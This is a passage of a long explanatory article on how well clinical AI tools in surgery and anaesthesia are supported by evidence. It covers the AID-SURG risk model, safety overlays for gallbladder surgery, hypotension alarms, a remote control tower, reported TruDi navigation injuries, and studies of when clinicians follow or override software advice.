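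Some surgeons consult a risk calculator only after choosing a treatment, so its prediction does not inform their decision. In interviews for *A Qualitative Study on Surgeon Perceptions of Risk Calculators*, emergency surgeons described using the figures to persuade patients to accept the treatment they already preferred. One said a calculator was useful "if you want to stack the deck against surgery". Others used it to reassure patients that an operation was less dangerous than they feared, or to check their own estimate. Showing patients the figures can help those who have misunderstood the danger.

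Patients' decisions may not depend on their predicted risk either. In the pilot study of the SURPAS calculator, *The value of the “Surgical Risk Preoperative Assessment System” (SURPAS)*, the predicted risks of 180 patients were unrelated to whether they decided to have the operation. Most faced planned surgery with a predicted risk of death well below 1%, so few had much reason to reconsider.

### How AID-SURG links a prediction to a plan

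Most risk calculators leave the surgeon to decide what to do about a risk of, say, 12%. Surgeons and data scientists at Zealand University Hospital in Køge, Denmark, built AID-SURG, a system that sets the response to a given risk beforehand. It is for patients having planned surgery intended to cure colon or rectal cancer.

The developers trained a model on Danish registry data to predict whether a patient would die within a year of the operation. The department uses the prediction at its multidisciplinary team conference, where surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists agree on a treatment plan. Clinch and Ebbesen (2023) did fieldwork in the department for their master's thesis, *Exploring Colorectal Cancer Surgeons Experience of Their Interactions*. They found that surgeons needed more training and information before the software could become an established part of their practice.

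The predicted risk places the patient in one of four groups: A (below 1%), B (1–5%), C (5–15%) or D (above 15%), according to Bräuner, Bruun and colleagues in *User perceptions of machine learning models as decision support for colorectal cancer*. Each group has a fixed package of care before, during and after surgery, with more intensive care for higher-risk groups.

A later Danish trial also uses packages labelled A to D, described in its ClinicalTrials.Veeva register entry, *The AIDPRO-CRC Trial*. Patients in groups A and B get the standard fast-recovery programme and have their operation sooner. For groups C and D, the hospital may postpone surgery by two to four weeks for prehabilitation, in which patients do physical training, improve their nutrition and have treatment for anaemia.

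This arrangement removes one source of inconsistency, because two surgeons who see the same prediction should offer the same care. It also makes care depend heavily on the thresholds. A patient with a predicted risk of 5.1% may have surgery delayed for weeks of preparation that a patient at 4.9% doesn't get, although the model can't reliably distinguish their risks.

### Results in Køge

The results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. *Artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary decision-making* (Nikitaras, Tsoti and Pramateftakis, 2026) reports that the model was developed on 18,403 patients, tested on 806 and used to guide treatment for 194. Some copies of the abstract give 19,403, which is the sum of all three groups. The University of Copenhagen's *Cancer patients experience fewer complications with help from artificial intelligence* says the tool was tested on 1,000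 patients, which is the sum of the 806 and the 194. Most of the patients in both totals did not receive the new care.

| Outcome | Standard care | Care guided by AID-SURG |
|---|---|---|
| Severe complications | 28.0% | 19.1% |
| Medical complications | 37.3% | 23.7% |

Among 194 patients, the difference in severe complications amounts to about 17 people. If real, that would be a large benefit, with roughly one patient spared a severe complication for every 11 treated. But with so few patients, the 19.1% is uncertain by about five or six percentage points in either direction. The university also reports 35% fewer readmissions and a possible saving of about 18,000 Danish kroner per patient.

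*Artificial intelligence and computational prediction models for risk stratification* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the threshold for "severe" here as a score above 20 on the comprehensive complication index, which combines all of a patient's complications on a scale from 0 to 100. A single complication that needs only medicines or a blood transfusion scores about 21, so even that counts as severe.

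The study compared patients treated before the hospital introduced the system with patients treated after. Other things may have changed in the meantime, such as staffing, surgical technique or the health of incoming patients. Statistical adjustment can account for some of these differences, but only those the hospital recorded.

The hospital also introduced the model together with the care packages, so even with better records, the study couldn't show how much each contributed. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*. Training, nutrition and treatment of anaemia could all reduce complications even if a surgeon chose the patients without software.

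As an invented example, suppose 200 of every 1,000 patients would benefit from the intensive package, which prevents one complication for every five of these patients who receive it. If surgeons without the model gave it to 150 of the 200, they would prevent 30 complications. If the model identified 170 for the package, they would prevent 34. A hospital that introduced the package and the model together would see 34 fewer complications, but only four of those would be due to the model. Similarly, in the Leeds trials of computer diagnosis, more than half of the gain in accuracy came with the paper form alone.

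### The AIDPRO-CRC trial

AIDPRO-CRC is a randomised trial that compares two ways of assessing patients' risk. Patients in both groups can get the same packages of care, A to D, which the participating hospitals already use. In one group, an experienced surgeon assesses each patient's risk, which determines the package. In the other, the assessment uses the risk-prediction model. If the randomisation works, any difference in results beyond chance should come from how the hospitals assessed risk.

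The researchers plan to include 1,200 patients at seven Danish hospitals, and an eighth hospital will coordinate the trial. They chose that number to detect a difference in cost, not in complications, and the trial has a 93% chance of detecting a saving of 94.90 US dollars per patient. They expect surgeons to put too many patients in the high-risk groups, so the model's main benefit may be avoiding intensive care for people who don't need it.

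That target is small compared with the saving of 18,000 kroner, or very roughly 2,700 dollars, reported for AID-SURG. The larger figure compares the whole programme with earlier care, while the smaller one compares two ways of sorting patients into the same programme. The gap suggests that the researchers don't rely on the model alone to produce most of the saving.

The trial may not show whether the model reduces complications. With 600 patients in each group, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in severe complications from 19% to 13%, but the model's effect could easily be smaller and still matter to patients. Surgeons who use the model for some patients may also start to judge the others in a similar way, which would make the groups more alike.

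The register entry describes a surgeon assessing risk with the model's help in one place and the model doing the assessment in another, so it is unclear which the trial is testing. A surgeon who is involved can correct the model's mistakes, but can also override it when it is right. Either way, the trial won't show whether predictions change the decision to operate, because the hospitals make that decision beforehand and independently of the trial.

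Syfrah gives October 2025 as the start date, and ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists the trial as enrolling patients. No results have appeared. The researchers plan to use the eventual results to apply for the CE mark, which a medical device needs for sale in the European Union. Ismail Gögenur, the surgeon who leads the work, is a founder and shareholder of the company that sells MDT+, a related program for presenting patients at team conferences. According to MedPath, if the groups differ, the lead investigator must write one abstract favouring the model and another favouring the surgeons before learning which group is which, a safeguard against biased interpretation.

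### When a surgical team disagrees with the model

Bräuner and colleagues watched teams use the AID-SURG model in a simulation called AID-SIM-2, published in July 2026. Teams from four hospitals in Denmark and Norway each discussed the same 24 former patients in their usual meeting rooms, put each patient in a risk group and suggested a treatment. Sessions varied in whether the team saw the model's risk group and whether it saw the patient's details in MDT+ or as ordinary text.

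The teams chose the same group as the model in 77 of 96 decisions, by a count of the published results for each patient. Seeing the model's answer didn't bring them closer to it. They chose a different group in 12 of 48 decisions with the model and in 7 of 48 without it, a difference that chance could explain.

The team and the model disagreed most about the sickest patients. In 9 of the 32 decisions where the model put a patient in group D, the highest-risk group, the team chose group C. In practice, that choice would mean less intensive preparation for the patient. The simulation can't show which was right, because the researchers did not compare either judgement with the patients' outcomes.

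Teams that agreed on risk could also disagree widely about treatment. For one patient in the model's group D, one team suggested removing part of the bowel if the patient was fit for surgery, another suggested palliative care, a third would have considered either, and the fourth suggested radiation. The two teams that saw the model's grouping both chose group C for this patient, while the two that didn't see it chose group D.

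Another patient needed repeated transfusions because her tumour bled constantly. She was in group D, partly because of her low blood count and poor physical condition. Many of the team were debating whether to operate until one surgeon exclaimed, "But she is bleeding!" Most of them then changed their minds, because removing the tumour would stop the bleeding that was making her so weak. Her anaemia raised the model's predicted risk of a bad outcome, but the model could not take into account that surgery could cure the anaemia. As in the calculator trial, the prediction did not include the risk of not operating.

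In interviews afterwards, some clinicians worried that colleagues would refuse surgery to patients labelled high-risk, or would question the model less after using it every day. One wanted to see which factors raised each patient's risk, because a team can treat anaemia but can't change a patient's age. Knowing these factors would also help with choosing a package. A model that predicts death within a year finds patients who are likely to do badly, who are not always the ones that training and nutrition can help.

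The participants viewed the tool favourably overall, mainly because they expected it to make care more consistent. They said that whether a patient hears about prehabilitation currently depends on the surgeon. Requiring every team to discuss it might achieve part of this consistency without a model. The participants' favourable opinions also deserve somewhat less weight because they were volunteers with an interest in the tool, and the researcher who interviewed them had also trained them to use it.

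Software that recommends a treatment can disagree with the team more directly. Nikitaras and colleagues describe a test of three language models on 1,423 bowel cancer cases, in which the models agreed with the team's decision 62.5% to 65.4% of the time. In a smaller study of an older model, ChatGPT-4, the team's plan followed the German guideline in 94.1% of the cases where the model and the team differed substantially before treatment. In 30 patients whose cancer had spread to the liver, agreement rose from 66.7% to 93.3% once the researchers gave the software a human judgement of whether surgeons might be able to remove the tumours, which is one of the hardest judgements in such a case.

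The review also cites a study of live team meetings covering many kinds of cancer, where AI input refined 10.3% of final recommendations and replaced 3.4%. Such software can therefore change decisions, at least occasionally, but these percentages don't measure whether the changed decisions were better for patients.

### How few models reach patients

Few systems have got as far as AID-SURG. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a 2025 review, included 14 studies of decision support and outcome prediction. Eleven were retrospective, meaning they used records of past patients. Such studies can measure a model's accuracy, but no surgeon had the chance to act on its predictions.

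Mevik, Woldaregay and colleagues reviewed prospective tests of AI models in *Application of AI Models for Preventing Surgical Complications* (2026). They screened 275 records and included 19 studies. Eleven were of a single product, the Hypotension Prediction Index, which warns anaesthetists of falling blood pressure during an operation. Its manufacturer funded most of those studies. The other eight included studies of the college's calculator, POTTER, MySurgeryRisk and SURPAS, as well as the Periop ORACLE trial with anaesthesia staff.

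Only a few of the models were in routine use. Mevik and colleagues attribute this to cost, ethical concerns, lack of trust, and software that is awkward to use or doesn't fit the working day. Only two of the 19 studies collected clinicians' opinions of the tool, so it is hard to say which obstacle matters most. The review's search ended in January 2025, before the AID-SURG results appeared.

At least two of the 19 studies that the review counts as prospective did not test a tool during patients' care. In the study of MySurgeryRisk, 67 surgeons tried the tool on 100 cases, and in the study of the college's calculator, 80 surgeons tried it on 10 cases. Neither study could show whether patients had fewer complications because a surgeon saw the prediction.

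## Guidance and warnings during an operation

The gallbladder is a pouch under the liver that stores bile. It empties through the cystic duct into the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. To remove the gallbladder, a surgeon clips and cuts the cystic duct and the small artery that supplies the gallbladder, but must not cut the common bile duct, which lies close to both.

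Most surgeons remove the gallbladder by keyhole surgery, watching a camera picture on a screen. Fat and inflammation can hide the anatomy, and pulling on the gallbladder can bring the cystic duct into line with the common bile duct, so that the surgeon mistakes the common bile duct for the cystic duct, which is the one to cut. A patient whose common bile duct has been cut may need major surgery to reconnect the liver to the gut, and can have scarring and infections for years.

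Surgeons guard against this error with the critical view of safety, which sets three conditions to meet before cutting anything:

1. The surgeon has cleared the fat and fibrous tissue from the triangle between the cystic duct, the duct coming out of the liver and the liver's edge.
2. She has separated the lowest part of the gallbladder from the liver, so that she can see the liver behind it.
3. She can see two structures entering the gallbladder, and only two.

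The common bile duct doesn't end in the gallbladder, so a surgeon who has cleared the area and can follow both structures into the gallbladder is very unlikely to be looking at the wrong duct. Software can show her where it is safe to work as she clears the tissue and then, just before she cuts, check whether she has met the three conditions.

### Colouring safe and unsafe zones

GoNoGoNet, one of the best-known programs for the first task, is a segmentation network like those that outline decay on bitewings. It scores every pixel in a frame of the surgical video, then colours areas where dissection is safe ("Go") green and areas where it is dangerous ("No-Go") red. The network was trained on frames on which experienced surgeons had drawn the two zones. During an operation, it has to update the zones continually as the camera moves and smoke or blood obscures the view.

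A "Go" zone, or zone of safety, is a judgement about where good surgeons would be willing to cut, so its reference standard can't be firmer than their opinion. Researchers can check for tooth decay more directly, by sawing the tooth open.

A Japanese program based on the Tokyo Guidelines of 2018 narrows that judgement by tying it to landmarks. Sonoda, Abe and Nakano describe it in the *International Journal of Surgery*. The program highlights the surface of the gallbladder, which the surgeon should stay close to, and an "alert zone" of tissue around the main bile duct. The zone's upper border is an imaginary line that starts at Rouvière's sulcus, a groove on the underside of the liver. The developers trained its neural network on 73 videos and tested it on 100 frames from 10 others.

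The overlap between the program's alert zone and the experts' was about 0.70, on the same measure that researchers use for outlines of decay. If the two zones are the same size, about 17% of the program's zone lies outside the experts' zone, and the program leaves the same share of the experts' zone uncoloured. A missing strip matters more along the upper border, where the surgeon might start cutting, than deep inside the zone, where it is harmless if she never goes near it.

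Sonoda and colleagues also ran a randomised pilot with 10 surgical trainees in their fifth or sixth year after qualifying. Each answered 20 safety questions about video clips, with or without the coloured overlay. Trainees without the overlay chose a safe point for the incision 58% of the time, compared with 90% for those with it. They recognised the outline of the gallbladder 70% of the time without the overlay and 92% with it.

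A gap of 32 points is large, but the answers came from only 10 people, so one or two weak trainees in the unaided group could account for much of it. The test may also have been fairly easy with the overlay on. If the right answer was a point outside the alert zone, as the guideline suggests, the program was displaying something close to the answer. The trainees were also picking points on a paused video, not operating, so they didn't have to hold the gallbladder steady, deal with bleeding, or decide when to look at the overlay.

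### Scoring the critical view

Other software assesses whether the surgeon has achieved the critical view. Such a program usually outlines the ducts, artery, gallbladder and liver first, then estimates whether the picture meets each of the three conditions. If a program assessed each condition correctly 90% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all three right only 73% of the time.

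The more serious error is to report a complete view when one condition is missing, because the surgeon may then cut the wrong duct. If the program reports that a condition is missing when the view is complete, she may spend a few more minutes dissecting, which carries some risk of its own in inflamed tissue. A developer should therefore set a high threshold for declaring the view complete, even though surgeons will find some of the warnings unnecessary.

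A group in Strasbourg has run this kind of software during real operations. BJS Academy's *AI assistance in the operating room*, the researchers' own account, describes separate networks running at once on one computer to recognise the stage of the operation, track the instruments, outline the anatomy and assess the critical view. Ordinary operating rooms lack the equipment to capture the video and run such models, so the researchers used experimental rooms and hardware supplied through a partnership with the chip maker NVIDIA. They showed that the models could deliver predictions in real time. Surgeons, staff and people watching a live broadcast agreed that the predictions could be useful, but their opinions of a demonstration are weak evidence that surgeons would operate more safely.

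### Testing whether the guidance prevents injuries

Most of this software is at an earlier stage than the Strasbourg system. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (August 2026), a preprint review, examined in detail 39 reports of models for this operation.

| Stage reached | Reports |
|---|---|
| Tested on stored videos, usually the developers' own | 24 |
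| Tested on later videos or videos from other hospitals | 8 |
| Tried out in an operating room | 6 |
| Monitored after introduction into practice | 1 |

None of the studies in the review showed fewer bile duct injuries or any other benefit to patients. The only study of a system already in practice measured how surgeons operated rather than patient outcomes. The review also found that difficult gallbladders were underrepresented in the data. This is a serious gap because an experienced surgeon has little need for a coloured overlay when the anatomy is obvious.

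Bile duct injuries are also too rare to measure reliably in a small trial. If they happen in 4 of every 1,000 operations, which is roughly in line with the rates surgeons report, and software halves that, a trial would need about 23,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers therefore tend to measure whether surgeons achieve the critical view. They make the reasonable assumption that surgeons who achieve it more often will cut the wrong duct less often.

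The University Health Network, a hospital group in Toronto, has registered a randomised trial called *AI and Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*. Ten surgeons or surgical fellows will each perform five operations, either with two AI models or in the usual way. The models give feedback on safe dissection and on the critical view. A research coordinator runs them on a monitor in the operating room, and the surgeon can ask to switch between them or turn them off. Expert surgeons who don't know which operations had AI assistance will watch the recordings, judge whether the surgeon achieved the critical view, and record how much of the dissection stayed above a "line of safety". The researchers will also check patients' records after 30 days.

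The blinded review is a strength, because a judge who knew that the software had approved the view might be more likely to approve it too. The trial's weakness is its small size. With 25 operations in each group, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 50% to 85% in the share of operations that achieve the critical view, and would probably miss a smaller but still valuable improvement. Even the 80% figure is too high, because the trial assigns surgeons, rather than individual operations, to groups. Each group has only five surgeons, so one exceptionally careful surgeon would supply a fifth of its results. The Berlin trial of dental software avoided this problem by having every dentist work both with and without the software.

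The register listed the Toronto trial as enrolling in February 2026, and no results have appeared.

### Warnings of low blood pressure

Anaesthesia staff get far more automated warnings during operations than surgeons do, and researchers have tested those warnings on many more patients. The evidence here and in the next part comes from anaesthesia, so it applies to surgeons only indirectly.

The Hypotension Prediction Index is meant to warn of low blood pressure several minutes before it happens. Its input is the pressure wave of each heartbeat, usually measured through a thin tube in an artery. The software calculates features of the wave, such as how steeply the pressure rises and falls, and combines them into a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means that the average pressure is more likely to drop below 65 millimetres of mercury (mmHg), a common definition of hypotension. The monitor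 typically raises an alarm at 85. Staff can then try to prevent the drop by giving fluid or a drug that raises blood pressure.

The review by Mevik and colleagues lists seven small randomised trials of the index, with between 34 and 214 patients each and 626 in total, including a comparison group of earlier patients in one trial. Edwards Lifesciences, which makes the index, helped to fund five of them, though according to the review, the researchers stated that the company had no part in conducting those trials.

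Two of the trials had conflicting results. Wijnberge and colleagues (2020) studied 60 patients in the Netherlands and found much less hypotension when staff used the index. Maheshwari and colleagues (2020) studied 214 patients in the United States and found no reduction. The American staff gave no treatment after about half of the alarms, perhaps because the alarms came too late to act on, the treatment plan was too complicated, or staff ignored them. An alarm can't reduce hypotension unless staff act on it, so the American result is rather good evidence of what happens when a hospital installs the index, but poor evidence about its accuracy.

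Critics object, more basically, that the index largely tracks the patient's current blood pressure. This objection stems from how the developers chose their training data. They took examples of hypotension from shortly before the pressure fell below 65, and examples of stable patients from long stretches in which it stayed above 75. They left out patients whose pressure hovered between 65 and 75 and then recovered.

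Suppose 100 patients have a blood pressure of 70. In 50 of them it is about to fall below 65, which counts as hypotension, and in the other 50 it is about to recover. If the developers discard the data from the 50 who recover, every remaining patient becomes hypotensive. A crude rule, "raise the alarm whenever the pressure is below 75", would then be right for all of them, and a model trained on the data will learn something close to it. In the operating room, where some patients do recover, half of those alarms would be false.

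Despite this criticism, the index may still be useful. An alarm at a pressure of about 75 may prompt an anaesthetist to act earlier, which could explain the Dutch result. But any monitor can give that alarm without a model. A fair test would therefore compare the index with a simple pressure alarm set somewhat above 65, but most of the trials compared it with standard care. The trials also measured blood pressure more than its consequences. Low pressure during surgery is associated with damage to the heart and kidneys, but these trials are too small to show whether the index prevents any of it.

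### A control tower for operating rooms

At Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis, researchers tested a remote room, the Anesthesiology Control Tower, where an anaesthesiologist and a few assistants watched dozens of operations on a dashboard. Software raised alerts from the patients' vital signs, laboratory results and records, and the tower's staff decided which to pass on to the operating room, partly to spare their colleagues from alert fatigue. They also reviewed the plans for some patients and sent advice.

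The researchers tested the tower in two large randomised trials. Each day, the software randomly assigned every operating room either to get the tower's advice or to work as usual. The tower monitored both groups but contacted rooms in the usual-care group only in an emergency.

*An Intraoperative Telemedicine Program to Improve Perioperative Quality Measures* (King, Gregory and colleagues, 2023) reports the first trial, ACTFAST-3, which covered 26,254 patients between 2017 and 2019. It had two main outcomes. At the end of surgery, 66.4% of patients were warm enough with the tower and 66.7% without it. The share of diabetic patients whose blood sugar was not too high was 85.8% in both groups, although staff measured these patients' blood sugar during surgery more often when the tower was advising them, 68.7% of the time compared with 63.8%.

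The software raised more than 126,000 alerts during the trial, but the tower's staff contacted the operating room in only 1,636 of the 12,980 operations they were supposed to help with (12.6%). The staff reported that this contact changed the patient's care in 603 operations (4.6% of the total). Even if all 603 contacts had been about body temperature, a third of those patients would otherwise have been cold, and the advice had kept all of them warm, the share of warm patients would have risen by only about 1.5 percentage points. Few of the alerts concerned temperature or blood sugar. The most common were about blood pressure and circulation, and about preventing nausea.

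The second trial, TECTONICS, ran from July 2019 to January 2023 and measured more serious outcomes. By then the tower's staff also had machine-learning predictions of each patient's risk to help them choose whom to review. *Effect of telemedicine support for intraoperative anaesthesia care on postoperative outcomes* (King, Fritz and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 71,927 operations.

| Outcome | With the tower | Usual care |
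|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Respiratory failure | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Acute kidney injury | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| Delirium in intensive care | 32.6% | 32.1% |

The tower passed on alerts for 2,044 of the 35,302 patients in its group, or 5.8%. Some of its logs were lost, so the true share was probably a little higher. If the alerts had cut these patients' risk of kidney injury by a third, the rate for the whole group would have fallen by only about 0.14 percentage points, far too little for even this trial to detect. TECTONICS therefore doesn't rule out that the alerts helped these patients.

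The results are better evidence about the case reviews. The tower sent advice from these reviews for about 27% of the patients in its group. If that advice had cut kidney injury by a third among those patients, the overall rate would have fallen by about 0.6 percentage points, which is roughly the largest drop consistent with the results. A benefit that large is unlikely, though a smaller one is possible.

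In a random sample of the cases in which the tower contacted the operating room, staff there followed its advice about half the time. Some may have had information that the tower's staff lacked. The comparison may also have understated the tower's effect, because many of the hospital's anaesthesia staff took turns working in the tower. A doctor who had spent a week sending reminders about blood sugar probably remembered them when treating her own patients, whichever group they were in.

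Both trials tested software, remote experts and messages as a package, so they can't show whether the alerts were inaccurate, the experts chose the wrong ones, or the anaesthetists in the room were already dealing with most problems. I think the last explanation probably matters in a teaching hospital, where the person who gets an alert about low blood pressure is usually looking at the same monitor.

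### The TruDi sinus navigation system

Sinus surgeons work within millimetres of the eyes, the brain and the carotid arteries, which carry blood to the brain. Many use a navigation system, which tracks the tip of an instrument and shows its position on a CT scan taken before the operation. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, had sold one called TruDi for about three years when it added machine learning. In September 2021 it announced two new features, TruSeg and TruPath (Acclarent, 2021).

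According to NS Medical Devices, TruSeg labels structures such as the eyes and brain on the scan, and the system can then alert the surgeon when an instrument comes close to one. TruPath calculates the shortest route between two points that doesn't cross bone. In the terms used for other decision support, the alert is a flag and the route is closer to a recommendation.

Both features depend on registration, an older part of the system that lines up the scan with the patient's head. In UTHealth Houston's *Assessment of Surgical Navigation Accuracy During Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (2024), the surgeon Martin Citardi, who studied TruDi in routine operations, puts the ideal error below 1 millimetre and the real-world error of navigation systems above 1.5, and says some surgeons report more than 3. If the system warns at 3 millimetres from the eye socket and registration is off by 2, the instrument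 could be just 1 millimetre away when the alert sounds, even if TruSeg has labelled the scan perfectly.

In February 2026, Reuters published an investigation of TruDi and other devices, which Tuoi Tre News reprinted as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). Before TruDi had AI features, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards, it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. Reports from late 2021 to November 2025 describe injuries to at least 10 people. In most of these cases, the system allegedly showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. Spinal fluid reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

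### The two Texas lawsuits

Both stroke patients sued. Erin Ralph had her operation on 23 June 2022, according to the AI Incident Database's *Erin Ralph*. Her surgeon at a Fort Worth hospital, Marc Dean, was inflating a small balloon to widen a sinus opening. Her suit alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" him, that a carotid artery was injured, and that the resulting clot caused her stroke. Surgeons later removed part of her skull to give her brain room to swell. In court, her lawyer cited Dean's records as evidence that he did not realise how close he was to the artery, but a court order kept Reuters from seeing those records.

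Before suing Acclarent, Ralph had tried to question the company under oath. She was then considering three explanations for her injury: negligence by the surgeon, negligence by the doctor monitoring her nerves, or a defect in the device, according to eDiscovery Today's *Mandamus Relief Granted for Presuit Deposition and Production Order* (2024). A trial judge granted her request, but in June 2024 the Texas Court of Appeals directed the judge to reverse that order (*In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, 2024). The appeals court found that she had offered no facts or evidence showing why she needed the testimony before filing a suit, and it did not decide whether the device was defective.

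Donna Fernihough had her operation in May 2023, with the same surgeon and the same system. In her suit, in federal court in Fort Worth, she alleges that her carotid artery "blew" and that she had a stroke that day. She also alleges that Acclarent's president wanted AI in the product "as a marketing tool", that Dean warned the company of unresolved problems, and that the company set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the technology. The 80% figure means little unless we know what it measures. An 80% overlap between two outlines of an eye could be harmless, but a proximity alert that failed one time in five would not be. Reuters could not establish whether Dean gave the warning, but found that Acclarent had paid him more than $550,000 in consulting fees through 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi.

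Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it distributed the system but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the system, its AI and any alleged injury. Both suits were ongoing when Reuters reported on them in February 2026.

### What the reports can't establish

A report to the FDA records that somebody linked an event to a device. It may be unverified or lack detail, and the agency sometimes receives several reports about one event. Integra is right that such a report may show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong.

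The reports also don't give a rate, because they don't include the number of operations. Suppose surgeons used TruDi in 5,000 operations before the AI features and 50,000 after (both figures are invented). Eight reports in the first period would be 1.6 per 1,000 operations, and 100 in the second would be 2 per 1,000, a small increase. If use had only doubled, the rate would have risen about sixfold. Hospitals may also have become more willing to report problems, and many injuries are never reported to the agency.

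Even if the rate did rise, the AI may not be the cause, because other parts of the system also changed. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) describes one such change. In September 2023, Acclarent told customers to stop using one software version with a particular curette, a scraping instrument, until they had installed an update. The screen could show the curette's tip in the wrong place, which risked spinal fluid leaks and damage to vision and the base of the skull. The FDA gave the cause as a "software design change" and did not mention AI.

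The recall makes it more believable that TruDi sometimes showed instruments in the wrong place, which is the central allegation in most of the injury reports. But the recall concerned a curette, while both lawsuits arose from balloon procedures, so it doesn't explain either stroke. The same surgeon used TruDi in both operations, so the strokes alone can't show whether the system, the surgeon or something else common to both operations contributed.

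For each operation, an investigator would need the system's records of the software version, the accuracy of the registration, where the screen showed the instrument, and whether TruSeg or TruPath was on. If both features were off, the AI could hardly have misled the surgeon, even if another part of the system failed. If TruSeg was on, an expert could compare its labels with the original scan.

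## When clinicians follow advice and when they override it

The two Texas lawsuits allege that a surgeon trusted a navigation screen that was wrong. The American anaesthesia staff gave no treatment after about half of their hypotension alarms. They may have failed to act on correct alarms, or they may have been right to wait. The number of untreated alarms can't settle this, because it doesn't show which alarms were correct.

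| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | The patient benefits from it | The clinician rejects good advice |
| Advice is wrong | The clinician adopts the error | The clinician catches the error |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance avoids both, so the clinician has to tell correct advice from wrong advice and follow only the correct advice.

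A hospital that records only how often surgeons override software can't tell whether they override the right recommendations. Suppose two surgeons receive the same 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right, and each overrides 10. The first overrides the 10 wrong ones and chooses correctly each time, so all 100 of her decisions are correct. The second overrides 10 correct recommendations and accepts the 10 wrong ones, so only 80 of his decisions are correct. He would have made 90 correct decisions by accepting every recommendation, and about 82 by choosing his overrides at random.

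In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment in which the advice was right 75% of the time, participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials. About two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. Even if all the other overrides led to the right answer, participants were correct in at most 64% of trials, whereas always following the advice would have made them correct in 75%. The experiment also compared ways of presenting the advice, and one version made participants more willing to follow it than another did, but no better at judging it. The share of correct advice they followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, while the share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%.

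Counting how often clinicians accept wrong advice can also mislead, because some of them were already wrong without it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 diagnoses that pathologists made with software. The software was wrong in 120 cases, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its answer in 93 of them (77.5%). In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had already been wrong without the software. In the other 12, the pathologist abandoned a correct diagnosis, which is 10% of the cases with wrong advice and 0.2% of all cases. How serious automation bias appears therefore depends on which percentage is reported.

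Measuring two rates avoids most of this confusion: the share of a clinician's own errors that she corrects when the advice is right, and the share of her own correct answers that she keeps when the advice is wrong. Both should be high, but a clinician can easily raise the first and lower the second by trusting the software more in general, or do the reverse by trusting it less.

### Surgeons and wrong advice

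The most detailed figures for surgeons come from a hospital in Seoul. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) had 13 ear surgeons and residents diagnose 100 eardrum images and then repeat the task three months later with software. The software gave the right main diagnosis for 95 images, and the researchers had not planted its five errors.

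| | Professors (3) | Senior residents (5) | Junior residents (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without software | 78.7% | 65.0% | 54.4% |
| Correct with software | 89.7% | 93.8% | 86.6% |
| First diagnosis differed from the software's | 76 | 187 | 236 |
| Overrode the software in those cases | 26 (34%) | 30 (16%) | 48 (20%) |
| Overrides that gave the right diagnosis | 11 (42%) | 14 (47%) | 8 (17%) |

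The senior and junior residents overrode the advice at similar rates, but the seniors were right nearly three times as often when they did. The professors overrode it the most and ended up less accurate than the senior residents, though three professors are too few to say much about professors in general.

Clinicians more often overrode the software when it was right than switched to a wrong answer after disagreeing with it. Across all 13 readers, they overrode correct advice at least 55 times, while those whose first diagnosis differed from the software's switched to a wrong answer 16 times. The balance could easily change with less accurate software or harder images, and Yi and colleagues had excluded every image on which their two experts disagreed.

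Of 46 correct diagnoses that became wrong in the second session, 33 had originally matched the software's answer, so following the software can't explain those changes. Yi and colleagues attribute them to ordinary inconsistency, since people who look at the same image three months apart don't always reach the same diagnosis. Without this breakdown, all 46 errors could have been mistaken for automation bias.

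*Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study by Leon and colleagues in which cardiac surgeons rated five language models' answers to 15 complicated cases, then saw expert answers and could revise their ratings. They withdrew approval in 7.57% of ratings and newly gave it in 2.59%, which suggests that they had at first accepted some reasoning that sounded plausible but was wrong. However, the surgeons were judging text with no patient to treat, and the expert answers may have swayed them just as the models' answers had.

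Surgeons follow wrong suggestions from people too. OR Manager (2025) describes an experiment in which orthopaedic surgeons worked through cases with an incorrect referral diagnosis. The researchers found confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, in 26.3% of first diagnoses and 19.5% of final ones. When clinicians seem to trust a machine's wrong advice, the reason may therefore be partly that any diagnosis is hard to ignore once it has been suggested.

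Published experiments in which errors are deliberately added to dental software are hard to find. The closest evidence is indirect. For example, Munich's most experienced dentists found a smaller share of disease when they had software that missed many lesions. Nobody has shown how often a deliberately misplaced mark would lead a dentist to drill a sound tooth.

### Planted errors in mammography

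Radiologists have taken part in much stricter tests. In the best-known one, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks. For each mammogram, they were shown a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

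| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
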